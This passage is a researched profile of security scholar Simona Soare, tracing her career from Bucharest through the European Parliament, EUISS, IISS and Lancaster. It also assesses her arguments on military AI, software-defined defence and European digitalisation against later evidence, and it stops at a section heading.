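# Simona Soare: career, research and publications on defence technology and military AI

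## Who is Simona Soare, and how did her career begin?

Simona R. Soare is an international security scholar who studies how armed forces adopt new technology, especially software and artificial intelligence. She trained and first taught in Bucharest, worked as an adviser in the European Parliament, and spent time at two research institutes before joining Lancaster University in England. Most of her writing is about how European armed forces use digital technology, how they compare with American forces, and what the EU and NATO can do about the difference.

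Two terms come up throughout her work. "Emerging and disruptive technologies" is the NATO and EU label for technologies such as AI, quantum computing and autonomous systems that may change how wars are fought. Interoperability is the ability of different countries' forces and equipment to work together and exchange data. For example, a French drone and a Polish artillery battery are not interoperable if the drone cannot pass a target's position to the battery.

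The outline of her career comes from short biographies on the websites of her employers and hosts. The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS), an EU agency that researches foreign and security policy, has the fullest biography for her early career. *Dr Simona Soare*, a profile from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), covers the later years. RUSI is a defence think tank in London where she holds a fellowship. Between the EUISS and Lancaster, she worked at the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), also in London, which publishes a yearly survey of the world's armed forces.

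| Years | Position |
|---|---|
| 2008–2015 | Lecturer in international security, National School for Political and Administrative Studies, Bucharest |
| 2011 | Doctorate from the same school |
| No dates given | Analyst, Romanian Ministry of Defence |
| No dates given | Research associate, Université Saint-Louis, Brussels |
| 2015–2019 (2020 in one profile) | Adviser to a Vice-President of the European Parliament |
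| 2019–May 2021 | Senior Associate Analyst, EUISS, Paris |
| From 2021, probably until 2023 or early 2024 | Research fellow, IISS, London |
| By May 2024 | Lancaster University |

The last two rows rest partly on inference. RUSI gives no dates for the IISS post, but the IISS reports in her list of publications date from November 2021 to August 2023. The earliest research project on Lancaster University's page *Dr Simona Soare* began on 1 February 2024, and the university also lists her as an invited speaker at a naval conference event there on 8 May 2024. She now combines the university post with work for NATO's Science and Technology Organisation, through which the allies run joint defence research. CREST's *Simona R. Soare* lists her as co-chairing two panels on AI there.

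The person described usually supplies the original text for biographies of this kind, and organisers copy it from one another. ITEC's *Dr. Simona Soare*, a speaker profile for a military training conference, shares whole sentences with the RUSI page, so a date that appears in both is little better supported than a date from one source. Most differences between the profiles are small, but a few affect how one reads her early career.

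### Bucharest: doctorate, teaching and the ministry

Soare earned her doctorate at the National School for Political and Administrative Studies, a state university usually known by its Romanian initials, SNSPA. The EUISS describes the degree as a PhD in political science. RUSI, ITEC and *Simona R. Soare*, an author page on the site of the EU cyber diplomacy project EU Cyber Direct, list it as a PhD in international security, awarded in 2011. These are very probably the same degree, since universities commonly treat international security as a branch of political science and someone who works in defence has good reason to name the narrower field. None of the profiles gives the thesis title, which would help to settle the matter.

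Soare lectured on international security at SNSPA from 2008 to 2015, starting about three years before she received her doctorate. EU Cyber Direct says she has lectured for more than a decade, longer than the seven years the EUISS records. She may also have taught elsewhere, or EU Cyber Direct may be overstating her experience.

Before she went to the European Parliament, she also worked as an analyst for the Romanian Ministry of Defence, on transatlantic and European security. RUSI and ITEC write only "the Ministry of Defence", which a British reader would naturally take to mean the UK ministry, but the EUISS identifies it as the Romanian one. None of the profiles gives her dates or department there, and the job may have overlapped with her teaching.

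Romania had joined NATO in 2004 and the EU in 2007, and in 2011 it agreed to host an American missile-defence site at Deveselu, in the south of the country. So American strategy was a practical subject for an analyst in Bucharest, because what Washington wanted from its alliances directly affected what the ministry could plan for.

The EUISS says that Soare "has published extensively on American and transatlantic security", but it lists no titles from her Romanian years. One article that seems to date from that period, *Global Goliath vs. Global Leader: The United States' Difficult Choice*, is listed in a Czech library catalogue. It fills pages 54 to 87 of a double issue of *Monitor Strategic*. The title contrasts dominance with leadership but doesn't show which the author favours. The catalogue entry gives an issue number but no year, and it identifies the author only by name. This is probably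 the same Soare, since the subject and place of publication both fit her.

*Monitor Strategic* is a journal of security and defence studies published by the Institute for Political Studies of Defence and Military History. According to the institute's *General presentation*, it is a research body of Romania's Ministry of National Defence and works under the department for defence policy and planning. The institute produces historical research as well as studies and expert assessments of current security questions. A later issue of the journal, *Monitor Strategic* (2023), carried articles in English on the Black Sea and on extremism in the Western Balkans, and one in Romanian on Russian political rhetoric during the war in Ukraine.

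The article suggests that Soare was writing for defence officials as well as academics, which she continued to do in every later post. It doesn't establish that her ministry job was at this institute, since journals take articles from outsiders and no profile connects her with the institute.

### The fellowships and Brussels

Soare's biographies name two fellowships. One was from the US Department of State and, according to the EUISS, focused on US grand strategy, meaning how a country matches all its resources, including its armed forces, money and alliances, to its long-term aims. The subject closely fits her early interests, and this is the only time a profile links her training to a particular American debate. The biographies don't give the fellowship's year, length or host institution.

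The other was a Denton fellowship, which the EU Cyber Direct, RUSI and ITEC profiles list without explanation and the EUISS profile omits. It may be the James S. Denton fellowship at the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank that works on transatlantic relations, which would suit her field. But this is a guess based on the name, and the profiles do not confirm it.

She has also been a research associate at the Institut d'Études Européennes at Université Saint-Louis in Brussels. Only the EUISS mentions this, again without dates. Such a role usually gives a researcher an academic affiliation without a full teaching post, so she could have held it while working at the Parliament, whose committee work is mainly based in the same city, but the EUISS does not say whether she did.

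### Adviser in the European Parliament

In 2015 Soare became an adviser to a Vice-President of the European Parliament. EU Cyber Direct and RUSI describe her as the senior adviser on security and defence, while the EUISS calls her an "advisor". None of them names the Vice-President.

The European Parliament has fourteen Vice-Presidents. They chair debates when the President is absent and help to run the institution, but they remain ordinary members with their own committee seats and files. The office carries no defence portfolio. An adviser on security and defence would therefore have worked mostly on the member's committee business, reading proposals, drafting amendments and speeches, and following what governments and the European Commission were doing.

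Some of the European Parliament's work on defence consists of opinions that governments are free to ignore. A typical example from the period is its *Resolution on EU-NATO relations* (2018), which members endorsed on 13 June 2018. They held that neither organisation had a full range of tools against hybrid threats, which mix such things as sabotage, disinformation and cyber operations. They also asked the EU and NATO to share classified information and remove obstacles that slow the movement of troops and equipment across Europe. Nothing links Soare to this text, but EU-NATO relations became one of her research subjects at the EUISS. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) found that the EU still relied heavily on NATO, and on American assets in particular, for its ability to conduct operations, and reported that Parliament wanted closer ties with a focus on interoperability.

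Parliament had real power over the European Defence Fund (EDF), the EU fund that pays for joint defence research and development. CDE Almería, a European documentation centre in Spain, puts its size at €7.3 billion. For a typical grant, companies or laboratories from at least three countries have to apply together. The fund is meant to get European states to develop equipment jointly instead of each paying for its own version, and common equipment should make their forces more interoperable.

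The Fund had two main precursors, both much smaller:

- The Preparatory Action on Defence Research ran from 2017 to 2019 with €90 million. It was a trial of whether the EU budget could sensibly pay for military research at all.
- The European Defence Industrial Development Programme covered 2019 and 2020 with €500 million. It paid for the next stage, in which companies turn research into designs and prototypes.

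The development programme also gave a bonus to projects under Permanent Structured Cooperation (PESCO), an EU framework in which participating member states make political commitments to joint defence projects and provide most of the money themselves. The bonus raised the share of a prototype's cost that the EU could cover from 20 to 30 per cent. The Fund kept a similar incentive.

A parliamentary adviser could have had a part in this because the Commission proposed the industrial programme and then the Fund chiefly as measures for industry and research. In those areas, Parliament makes law together with the Council, where the governments sit. Under the EU treaties, the governments decide on foreign policy and military operations, and Parliament is only consulted. For the preparatory action, Parliament's influence came through its vote on the EU's annual budget.

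The Commission first proposes such a law. A committee of Parliament appoints one member, the rapporteur, to steer the text and propose changes, while the governments settle their own position in the Council. Negotiators from both sides then meet with the Commission until they agree on a common text, and Parliament and the Council each vote on it. Elected members lead the negotiations for Parliament, but officials and advisers work out much of the wording in technical meetings. A member who has to argue about which firms may receive public money needs someone who knows the defence industry.

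EU Cyber Direct goes further than the other profiles and calls Soare "the European Parliament delegate" during the negotiations on the Fund and its precursors. She most likely took part at the working level on the Vice-President's behalf. She could not have negotiated in her own right, since only members can commit Parliament to a text. Outsiders cannot tell how much she shaped the result, because amendments carry members' names and never their advisers'.

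The talks covered subjects close to those she later wrote about. The final regulation reserves between 4 and 8 per cent of the Fund's budget for disruptive technologies. It also bars funding for lethal autonomous weapons that leave no possibility of meaningful human control over strikes on people, a restriction Parliament had pressed for. It limits access for companies controlled by non-EU owners as well. The US government formally protested against those limits in May 2019, so a background in American strategy would probably have been useful in the talks.

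Parliament and the Council still argue over similar questions. In November 2025 their negotiators agreed to associate Ukraine with the Fund, according to *EU investments in defence*, a statement from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). In 2026 the Brussels news agency Agence Europe reported that they disagreed in talks on a wider defence package. The Council did not want to delegate powers to the Commission, while Parliament was prepared to be flexible. Parliament also favoured eligibility rules that would include countries with an EU security partnership.

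The profiles disagree about when Soare left her advisory post. The EUISS says she left in 2019 and joined its staff the same year. EU Cyber Direct, which the EUISS lists among its own projects, says she stayed until 2020. The earlier date seems more likely because it comes from the employer she moved to. The Vice-Presidents' terms also ended when the newly elected Parliament met in July 2019, so the one she advised would have had to win the office again for her job to continue unchanged. She could have gone on advising part-time, and the later date may come from the talks on the Fund, which continued until December 2020. If she did leave in 2019, she would still have been there for the whole negotiation of the industrial programme, which ended in 2018, and for the partial agreement on the Fund in February 2019, which settled most of the text but left the budget open.

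## What did she argue at the EU Institute for Security Studies?

Soare worked at the EUISS from 2019 to 2021, covering US security policy, transatlantic security and EU-NATO relations. According to EU Cyber Direct, she also led the institute's research programme on transatlantic security and defence. In *Great power competition and Euro-Atlantic defence in the High North*, a 2020 brief, she argued that the Arctic would be a stress test for European defence and for Europe's ties with Washington. Her main text from these years is about what happens to an alliance when its strongest member adopts AI faster than the others.

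In November 2019 the EUISS and the Finnish government, which then chaired the Council of the EU, held a conference on whether the EU and NATO could work together on AI. *The EU, NATO and Artificial Intelligence*, the unsigned conference report, records a view that AI could widen or narrow the gaps in interoperability between allies. Participants proposed a joint centre of excellence and common rules for sharing data, starting with how to label it. Someone also pointed out that the American military AI strategy did not mention NATO. The report attributes none of these points to Soare, but she made the last one herself four months later.

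In *Digital divide? Transatlantic defence cooperation on AI*, which the EUISS published in March 2020, Soare uses the term "transatlantic digital divide" for a widening gap between US and European forces in digital technology, including AI. She treats the gap as already real, but the divide as a risk the allies could still avoid.

### What the Pentagon wanted, and what stood in its way

The US Department of Defense released a summary of its AI strategy in February 2019. Soare read the strategy as an effort to keep American forces ahead of China and Russia. The department promised to develop AI systems, govern their use, train a workforce, lead on ethics and safety, and work with companies and allies. It also wanted to join sensors, computing and command into one network that could support multi-domain operations. These operations coordinate forces across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace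 so that an enemy has to respond to several threats at once.

The Pentagon's actual uses of AI in 2020 were more modest: sorting satellite images, modelling scenarios for commanders and predicting when special forces helicopters would need repair. Soare describes three obstacles to going further, and thinks European governments face them too.

One problem was the department's poor relationship with private firms, which outspend governments on new technology. The two sides distrusted each other, military buying took too long, and the data that firms needed was often missing or unreliable. Her example is JEDI, a $10 billion cloud computing contract. The Pentagon planned to use it to host a shared store of data and algorithms for all the armed services, but a long dispute over the award delayed both the contract and the store. The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in July 2021 with the dispute still in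 court, which supports her argument.

Soare also discussed the speed of adoption. The Pentagon wanted to adopt software within three months to two years, but its programmes took 7.5 years on average. Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone video, went from prototype to first upgrade in under three years. Soare calls such timelines misleading because they usually end with a small deployment in the unit that tested the system. Spreading it across the armed forces is much harder, especially on older equipment such as the F-16 fighter, which was not designed for a digital environment. She quotes a 2019 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, that warned the Pentagon to expect products only in the middle to long term, by which she means five to fifteen years.

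The last obstacle was money, because readiness (units that can fight now with what they have) competes for the same budget as modernisation (better equipment and new ways of fighting later). AI could ease this competition a little, since extending predictive maintenance to every Air Force aircraft would save an estimated $3–5 billion a year. But Soare doubted that these savings and the retirement of old equipment would free enough money, or that Congress and the services would accept the cuts.

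### How uneven adoption could weaken NATO

Soare then turns to Europe, starting from the claim that the United States will stay committed to defending it only if American and European forces can fight together. When American forces digitalise, European governments therefore have to imitate them, buy American equipment or fall behind. Only some can afford to keep up, and she expects a repeat of what happened with cyber capabilities, where a few allies built the full range and the rest settled for simpler versions or a useful speciality.

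The smaller allies would then depend on the larger ones for judgements as well as equipment. NATO takes decisions by consensus, so if one ally's systems detect preparations for an attack within minutes and another ally needs hours to check the evidence with its own analysts, the second must either trust a judgement it cannot test or delay the decision. Soare fears that such differences would slow joint decisions and encourage the US to act alone, and that Europeans could be drawn into an American conflict nobody intended.

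This mechanism is plausible, but it was a forecast, and her examples of American unilateralism, the withdrawal from Syria and the killing of the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, give it little support. Both were presidential decisions, and she offers no evidence that a gap in AI or information contributed to either.

Soare's more original argument is that if AI makes small units such as battalions easier to supply, hide and defend, Washington will struggle to justify a large troop presence in Europe on military or financial grounds. Those troops also have a political purpose. A force in the Baltic states may be too small to stop a Russian invasion, but it works as a tripwire, because an attack on it would kill Americans and so bring the US into the war. Replacing soldiers with machines could make the threat of American involvement less convincing, even if it improved the force's chances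 in battle. Soare doubts that automated warehouses of American equipment would reassure allies as much as soldiers do, and says that nobody yet fully understands the effect on deterrence.

That caution still seems right. The US Army announced in October 2025 that it would bring a brigade home from Romania and neighbouring countries without replacing it. But the official explanation was that European forces had become more capable, so the withdrawal is weak evidence for or against her forecast.

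Soare also sees an opening for Europe, because she thinks European forces have less old software to replace and could build AI into equipment they are still developing. But she notes that American AI programmes were taking under two years, while the few AI projects in PESCO, the EU framework for joint defence projects, had no delivery deadline. The comparison is a bit unfair by her own standard, since she had just explained why the short American timelines are misleading.

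### Where the numbers come from

Three figures support her claim that Europe was behind, and all of them describe the world of 2020 or earlier.

The most important figure for her argument is that seven of the 27 EU countries accounted for 90 per cent of European defence research and development on AI. If correct, it would show a divide within Europe as well as across the Atlantic. Soare gives no source for it, although the text has 37 footnotes, so readers can't check how it was calculated.

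She also cites a 2018 OECD paper reporting that the EU attracted 8 per cent of global private equity investment in AI. Most of that money went to the United Kingdom, and she estimates that the EU without the UK might attract about 4 per cent, roughly as much as Israel. This is better documented, but it measures private investment in AI companies generally, so it is at best indirect evidence about armies.

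Soare's third figure is the cost of closing the gap, which she puts at $30–50 billion a year for a decade. She cites a 2017 report by the Munich Security Conference, a yearly meeting of security officials and experts. Protothema's *Digitizing military will cost Europe up to €41 billion per year* (2017), which reproduces a Politico article, gives the report's estimate as €27.2–40.8 billion a year for five to seven years, covering Norway and the 28 countries then in the EU. The yearly amounts match once converted into dollars, but Soare's period is longer, so her total is $300–500 billion, compared with €136–286 billion in the original.

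Other accounts of the research give an even lower sum. *Now or Never*, an article by Bachmann, Bunde and colleagues based on the Munich study, puts the investment gap in connecting and digitising European forces at $120–140 billion in total. Another EUISS brief from 2020, *Protecting Europe in the age of quantum computing and the cloud*, gives the same total, spread out at $20–30 billion a year. The differences matter because Soare uses the cost to argue that Europe could hardly sustain the effort. A bill that ends after five to seven years is easier to pay, and European defence budgets have grown a great deal since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

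### Chinese technology and the recommendations

Near the end of the brief, Soare reports that 34 per cent of NATO members (about ten of the 29 at the time) and 48 per cent of NATO's partner countries were using AI-enabled Chinese surveillance technology. The data came from NATO and the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Some allies were also beginning to run Chinese and American systems side by side. She contrasts this use of Chinese technology with the Cold War, when allies did not use Soviet security technology nearly as widely.

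The comparison counts countries, so it doesn't measure scale. It also concerns surveillance systems, which police and city authorities commonly buy, so it doesn't show that Chinese software was inside NATO's military networks. Soare uses it mainly to introduce a political disagreement. Washington saw China as a military threat and believed it had little time to act, while Europeans saw China as a mostly economic rival and worried almost as much about becoming a "digital colony" of foreign technology firms.

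She recommends that Europeans adopt a strategy for military innovation, backed by political will, lasting funding and more joint research. She also calls for a common transatlantic approach to governing AI, including standards, ethical principles and ways to measure interoperability. She doesn't propose a specific measure of interoperability or say which body should set it.

A year later, she was more specific and more impatient with Europe in *European Defence and AI* (2021), a commentary for the Singapore research school RSIS. She wrote that France was the only EU member with an AI strategy for defence, and that European governments were mostly adding AI to programmes that were at least a decade old, such as SCORPION, the renewal of the French army's vehicles. Joint spending on defence research had fallen in 2019 to about 31 per cent of its 2007 level, and the EU and NATO had exchanged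 views on their AI strategies only twice since 2018. But she thought the new Biden administration made faster cooperation possible.

### Franke's comparison, and the position in 2026

Ulrike Franke, an analyst at the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), reached a similar diagnosis of the same relationship in *Artificial divide* (2021). Soare starts with what the Pentagon was building, whereas Franke starts with each side's reasons for cooperating. Europeans mainly wanted to keep AI ethical, and Americans mainly wanted to hold back China. The obstacles she finds are the damage of the Trump years, Europe's wish for digital independence, different views of China, and Brexit. She adds that if the EU hopes to sell "trustworthy AI" as a European speciality, it has a commercial reason not to share the label with the Americans.

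Soare and Franke both say that Europeans think about AI chiefly in economic terms and that France is the exception. Their agreement is weaker corroboration than it looks, because Soare cites an earlier article by Franke for the French exception.

They differ most on what to do first. Franke recommends starting within NATO with uncontroversial uses such as logistics and maintenance, and leaving autonomous weapons aside. This is practical, and joint supply procedures would help allies work together. But Soare worries most about dangers in intelligence and command, where one ally's machines shape another's decisions, and cooperation on logistics and maintenance would do little to reduce them.

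By 2026 the political side of the divide had worsened. In *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (2026), Antonio Calcara argues that a grand agreement on AI between the EU and the US is unfeasible for now. He warns of a drift into "managed interdependence", in which the US has more leverage and the two sides bargain case by case. Sweden and Greece have joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to keep China from controlling parts of the AI supply chain, but the EU has not. Calcara also notes that the Biden administration's rules on exporting AI chips, which Trump later withdrew, treated Poland, Greece and the Baltic states more strictly than other EU members. Soare had expected American technology to sort allies into tiers through differences in wealth and skill, but with these export rules Washington briefly did so by regulation.

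Calcara writes about chips and trade, however, and says little about whether forces can operate together. ECFR's *NATO's digital arsenal* describes an obstacle to this that predates military AI. Link 16, NATO's secure system for sharing battlefield data, carries confirmed targets but not the raw radar signals behind them, because computers in the 1990s could not have handled the volume. Manufacturers' proprietary software creates further barriers. An ally could therefore buy excellent AI and still be unable to feed it its neighbours' data, and more spending on AI research would not solve this.

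Soare's concern with common standards has held up better than her description of Europe as a follower. Europeans are no longer simply trying to catch up. In *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration*, Kliman (2026) describes governments on both sides of the Atlantic racing to build their own networks of defence start-ups and investors. In *AI and Allied Defence*, which compares the EU's work with NATO's, GLOBSEC identifies the main danger as "unmanaged decoupling", meaning that each develops systems and rules without checking that they fit the other's.

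### The two edited books

Soare edited *Turning the Tide: How to Rescue Transatlantic Relations*, which the EUISS published on 22 October 2020, less than two weeks before the American presidential election. The book leaves aside the quarrels over China, Russia and Iran. According to the EUISS, its aim is to find room to compromise in less studied areas, including military ties, democracy and strategic culture (roughly, a country's habits of thought about using force). Deni (2020) wrote on the military dimension, Katarina Kertysova on climate policy, and Mustasilta on conflict prevention, in *Preventing our way back to friendship*.

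The plan depended on the transatlantic relationship being sound enough to build on. In October 2025 the EUISS itself concluded that the second Trump administration had undermined the foundations of transatlantic trust. Cooperation in less contentious areas may still be worthwhile, but it is harder to argue that it would rescue the relationship.

Burton (2020), who wrote the strategic culture chapter, also edited the other book, *Emerging Technologies and International Security: Machines, the State, and War* (2021), with Soare and Reuben Steff. RUSI's profile of Soare gives a different subtitle, but the publisher, Routledge, and Lancaster University's catalogue both use this one. The subtitle echoes *Man, the State, and War*, the 1959 classic in which Kenneth Waltz looked for the causes of war in human nature, states and the international system. The editors similarly divide their material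 between the international system, the state, and society, including non-state groups. The fifteen chapters range from Chinese competition to deepfakes and 3D-printed guns, and Steff's chapter is about small states, which Soare had worried about in her brief.

Soare co-wrote the introduction and wrote the conclusion alone, which is about the changing relationship between society, security and technology. Her chapter, "Politics in the Machine", deals with the political context of emerging technologies and great power competition. The subject follows from *Digital divide?*, where she used the JEDI dispute as an example of how a country with plenty of money and technology can still fail to turn them into military power.

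## What did she argue at the IISS about software and European defence?

Soare joined the IISS after leaving the EUISS in 2021. According to RUSI, she was a research fellow for defence and military analysis there. A book published in 2023 still lists her as an IISS fellow.

In these years she turned from what AI might do to the alliance to the more basic question of whether European forces have the software and data that AI needs. She wrote *Leading Edge* (November 2021), on what drives defence innovation, with Fabrice Pothier, a former head of policy planning at NATO. She later cited it for the claim that governments cannot keep a technological lead by relying only on their own programmes and the traditional arms companies. Two reports from 2023 develop this in much more detail.

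### What "software-defined" means

RUSI lists the first of them under Soare's name alone, but she wrote it with Pavneet Singh, who writes on American defence technology, and Meia Nouwens, the IISS's specialist on China. The three do not say who wrote which chapter. The European chapter closely fits Soare's other work, so it is safer to credit her with that chapter than with the ones on the US and China.

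In *Software-defined Defence* (2023), Soare, Singh and Nouwens argue that armed forces still plan around hardware and treat software as an afterthought. A phone maker can add features through a software update, but armed forces mostly buy vehicles and aircraft that each have software written for that machine alone, and a new function may have to wait for a refit 12 to 16 years after the equipment enters service. Software-defined defence means designing forces so that software, which engineers can update quickly, determines what the hardware can do.

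The idea was already in circulation. Nand Mulchandani and John Shanahan, both former leaders of the Pentagon's AI centre, had published *Software-defined Warfare* in 2022. Soare and her co-authors widen it from a type of technology into a principle for organising a whole force, with four foundations:

- Software improves faster than hardware. It can add a function in weeks or months, while new hardware needs about a decade to make a similar difference.
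- Any system that needs data should be able to get it, whichever application collected it. A single French observation satellite takes over 1,000 high-resolution pictures a day, and analysts can examine 5 per cent of them at most.
- Engineers should treat software as part of the weapon from the first design. Eventually one operating system might run on every tank, and another on every fighter.
- People set the goals, and software extends what they can do. A Reaper drone needs more than 100 operators and support staff, and the authors want one person to be able to direct several machines.

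The third point is the best supported by figures. Software performed 8 per cent of the F-4 fighter's functions in 1960, 45 per cent of the F-16's in 1982 and 80 per cent of the F-22's in 2000. Yet it makes up only 1–2 per cent of the cost of large American aircraft and ship programmes, which may be why managers often leave it until late.

They also buy it by the old-fashioned "waterfall" method, in which a ministry fixes its requirements, then has the system designed, built, tested and released in strict order. "Agile" developers instead deliver small pieces and revise them as users respond. More than half of the Pentagon's major unclassified programmes used agile or similar methods in 2021–22, but fewer than a third of those delivered new functions less than six months apart.

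This principle is so broad that it is hard to test. Soare and her co-authors set no threshold for calling a force software-defined, so their comparisons between countries rest heavily on their judgement.

### Two jets with incompatible data links

Their clearest example is a pair of American stealth fighters, the F-22 and the F-35. Each has its own data link, which pilots use to pass information between aircraft without giving away their position. The two links are incompatible, so an F-35 that detects a target cannot send that information directly to an F-22.

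The US Air Force hoped to work around this in its Advanced Battle Management System, a programme to connect its sensors, aircraft and command posts. According to *Battle Management* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, a communications system aboard a KC-46 refuelling tanker would relay data between the fighters and commanders on the ground. The Air Force then dropped the F-22 from this first stage of the programme but kept the F-35.

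Soare and colleagues say that problems sharing data between the aircraft and the ground delayed the programme and cost an extra $600 million by the end of 2022, with nothing delivered to users. They call dropping the F-22 the only feasible short-term solution. GAO confirms that the Air Force had delivered no capability by January 2023, but officials told the auditors that they removed the F-22 partly because it would have a smaller role in the future force. Defense News' *F-22 cut from US Air Force data sharing prototype* (2023) also connects the decision with plans to reduce the F-22 fleet. GAO had found in 2020 that the Air Force began the programme without firm requirements or a cost estimate, so incompatible data links were not the only cause of the extra $600 million.

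Another of the IISS report's comparisons between these jets needs correcting. It gives 1,700 lines of code for the F-22 and 24,000 for the F-35, a 14-fold increase. These figures must be in thousands, since Sullivan (2012), in *Joint Strike Fighter*, told Congress on GAO's behalf that the F-35 needed more than 24 million lines. The ratio also looks wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported Sullivan's estimate that the F-35 needed roughly three times as much code as the F-22, and according to *F-35 by the numbers* (2012), only 9.5 million of the 24 million lines are aboard the aircraft. The report probably compares the F-22's onboard electronics with everything the F-35 requires, including ground systems. Software grew a great deal between the two jets, but by much less than the report states.

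The F-35 now illustrates their argument better than it did in 2023. They mention its latest upgrade both as a costly overrun and as an early step towards common core software. From July 2023 the Pentagon refused to accept newly built F-35s for a year because the upgrade's software was not ready. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) still describes years of rising costs and delays in the wider modernisation effort.

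### Five countries and a transatlantic gap

The authors compare the US and China with the three European countries that spend most on defence.

| Country | Pledged defence research on AI, per year, 2018–22 | Main project or aim | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | $0.8–2.5 billion | A network joining sensors and weapons across all the armed services | Services that guard their own data and budgets; a budgeting process from the 1960s |
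| China | $0.3–1.6 billion | An "intelligentised" military by 2049 | Monopoly arms makers, poor military data and imported chips |
| UK | $0.4–0.5 billion | A "Digital Backbone" for sharing data throughout defence | Too few specialists, and shifting priorities |
| Germany | $0.2 billion | Digital command and communications for land forces | Slow procurement and little political agreement on military AI |
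| France | $0.1 billion | ARTEMIS, a French-controlled system for analysing military data | Late digital infrastructure and slow contracts |

These amounts are mostly pledges or estimates, and money alone does not explain how Soare and her co-authors judge each country. Germany pledged about twice as much as France, yet they place it furthest from software-defined defence. At a NATO demonstration in 2019, units of a German brigade could not exchange data with one another, and soldiers sent reconnaissance reports on their own unsecured mobile phones. France had a clearer plan but struggled to finish projects. Its defence innovation agency was running 454 projects worth €1.4 billion, and Soare and her co-authors found no public evidence that any had entered service.

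Soare and her co-authors conclude that a transatlantic gap in software-defined defence "has already emerged". They call it relatively narrow, because the Americans were struggling too, and think Europe could close it in the medium to long term. Three years earlier, in *Digital divide?*, Soare had treated a lasting divide as something the allies could still avoid.

Their evidence shows that the United States leads more in money, planning and experiments than in working equipment, as the battle-management programme illustrates. This weakness persisted in 2025, when GAO found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its investments in joint command and control and that the services were pursuing separate data projects. Europeans therefore have more time to catch up, but no finished American system to connect to.

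### Digitalisation, and how far Europe had got

In *Digitalisation of Defence in NATO and the EU*, published six months later, Soare (2023) discusses what has to come before software-defined defence. She distinguishes digitisation from digitalisation, which officials often confuse. Digitisation turns analogue information into digital form, such as when a clerk types a paper list of ammunition into a spreadsheet. Digitalisation means rebuilding an organisation's data, networks, procedures and skills around digital systems, so that a commander can see the current stock in every depot without asking anyone to compile a list.

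Her example suggests many countries had not managed this. When the EU organised joint purchases of ammunition after members had sent theirs to Ukraine, governments had great difficulty quickly reporting their stocks. Many forces still recorded the readiness of people and equipment by hand.

Soare places six countries (the UK, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands) on a scale with four levels, from "emergent" to "leader". She calls the levels generic and does not say which indicators she used or how she weighted them, so others could not reproduce the ranking. She may not have had access to better data. The EU's military staff had surveyed European forces in 2018 and 2019, but the results are classified, and officials told her only that they were unconvincing.

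She estimated that the UK put about 8.3 per cent of its defence budget into digital capabilities, compared with 6.8 per cent in the US and 0.4 per cent in Spain. But all six European countries together spent roughly $10–12 billion, about a fifth of the US total of $55.2 billion.

Soare's figure for Germany, €1.0–1.3 billion a year, is probably too low because it covers the ordinary budget but not the special fund Germany created after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. *Software-defined Defence* puts the digital part of that fund at €21 billion. Even spread over ten years, that would add about €2 billion a year and more than double the German total.

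She also argues that Europe must make significant progress on digitalisation before it can seriously consider using advanced AI on the battlefield. This is convincing for logistics or command networks, which depend on data from many places, but less so for self-contained weapons. Ukrainian units, for example, have flown drones that use AI to home in on a target and need little from a ministry's databases.

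### Would NATO and the EU meet their 2030 goals?

In July 2023, NATO adopted a strategy for carrying out its digital transformation. It wanted allies to be able by 2030 to conduct multi-domain operations, exchange data across all domains and base more decisions on data. The EU's own plan for digitalising forces dated from 2021. Soare judged that both would probably miss their 2030 milestones without major changes in the short term.

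Her main reason is how long these projects take. Officials and companies told her that European governments took two to three years to develop the concept for a digital capability. Procurement could then take two or three times as long, and delivery added three or four years. She estimates that the whole process takes a decade or more, so a project that began when NATO adopted its strategy would finish in 2033 at the earliest. German, Italian and Spanish projects already had timetables running to 2030 or 2035.

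NATO thought that at least 10 per cent of its workforce would need to be digitally literate by 2030, five times the level at the time. Its auditors had also found that delays in replacing old systems exposed its operational command to "an unacceptable level of operational risk".

The timescales come from unnamed interviewees, some of whom work for companies that sell digital systems and so have an interest in describing their customers as slow. Soare's comparison with industry, where she writes that digital transformation takes under two years on average, is weaker still because it relies on a newspaper article about small businesses. These are a poor guide to how long the same change would take in an army with thousands of old systems.

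Some later events count against her forecast. In March 2025 NATO bought Maven Smart System, an AI-supported command system from the American company Palantir, about six months after setting out what it needed. In June 2025 allies agreed to raise core defence spending to 3.5 per cent of GDP by 2035, which could reduce the underinvestment she described. The Maven purchase shows that NATO can buy software quickly when a product already exists, but it was for NATO's own operational command. Soare had warned in 2020 that a fast first deployment is a poor guide to how long it takes to spread a system through the forces.

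Most of the other evidence supports her. The European Commission's defence white paper of March 2025 still listed AI, cyber and electronic warfare among the critical gaps in European capabilities. German newspapers reported the same year that the army was struggling to fit and use the digital radios central to its land programme, one of the projects she had discussed. In 2026 Kliman described governments racing to build separate networks of defence start-ups. This resembles her warning that uncoordinated national projects could make European forces less interoperable.

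With four years left, her forecast looks more likely to be right than wrong for national forces. Even in 2030 it may be hard to tell, because most of the goals she quotes don't include numbers. NATO could declare that it "enables" multi-domain operations while many of its members still exchange data badly.

### Can AI make Europe more independent?

Soare also published two academic chapters in 2023. "European Military AI" is about why regional approaches are lagging behind, a complaint she had also made in her 2021 commentary for RSIS. "Algorithmic power?", in Cristiano, Broeders and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence and International Conflict in Cyberspace*, is about strategic autonomy, the EU's ambition to act in security and defence without depending on others.

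There she calls the adoption of AI in defence a "distraction" from that ambition. The EU has no common military strategy for using AI, and it still lacks more basic capabilities. She notes that the EU's planned rapid-reaction force of 5,000 troops was smaller than the American contingent that secured Kabul airport in August 2021. Outside constraints such as chip supplies and US-China rivalry would also limit Europe, whatever algorithms it developed.

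She argues that AI cannot supply political will. Even if software revealed a pattern of hostile Russian behaviour, governments could still disagree about what to do.

Although the two reports urge Europe to adopt software and AI faster, they are compatible with this chapter because they are about fighting effectively, while the chapter is about political independence. Still, "distraction" is too strong, since Soare accepts in the same chapter that European-made AI could reduce dependence on foreign suppliers, which is part of strategic autonomy.

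### The objection about command

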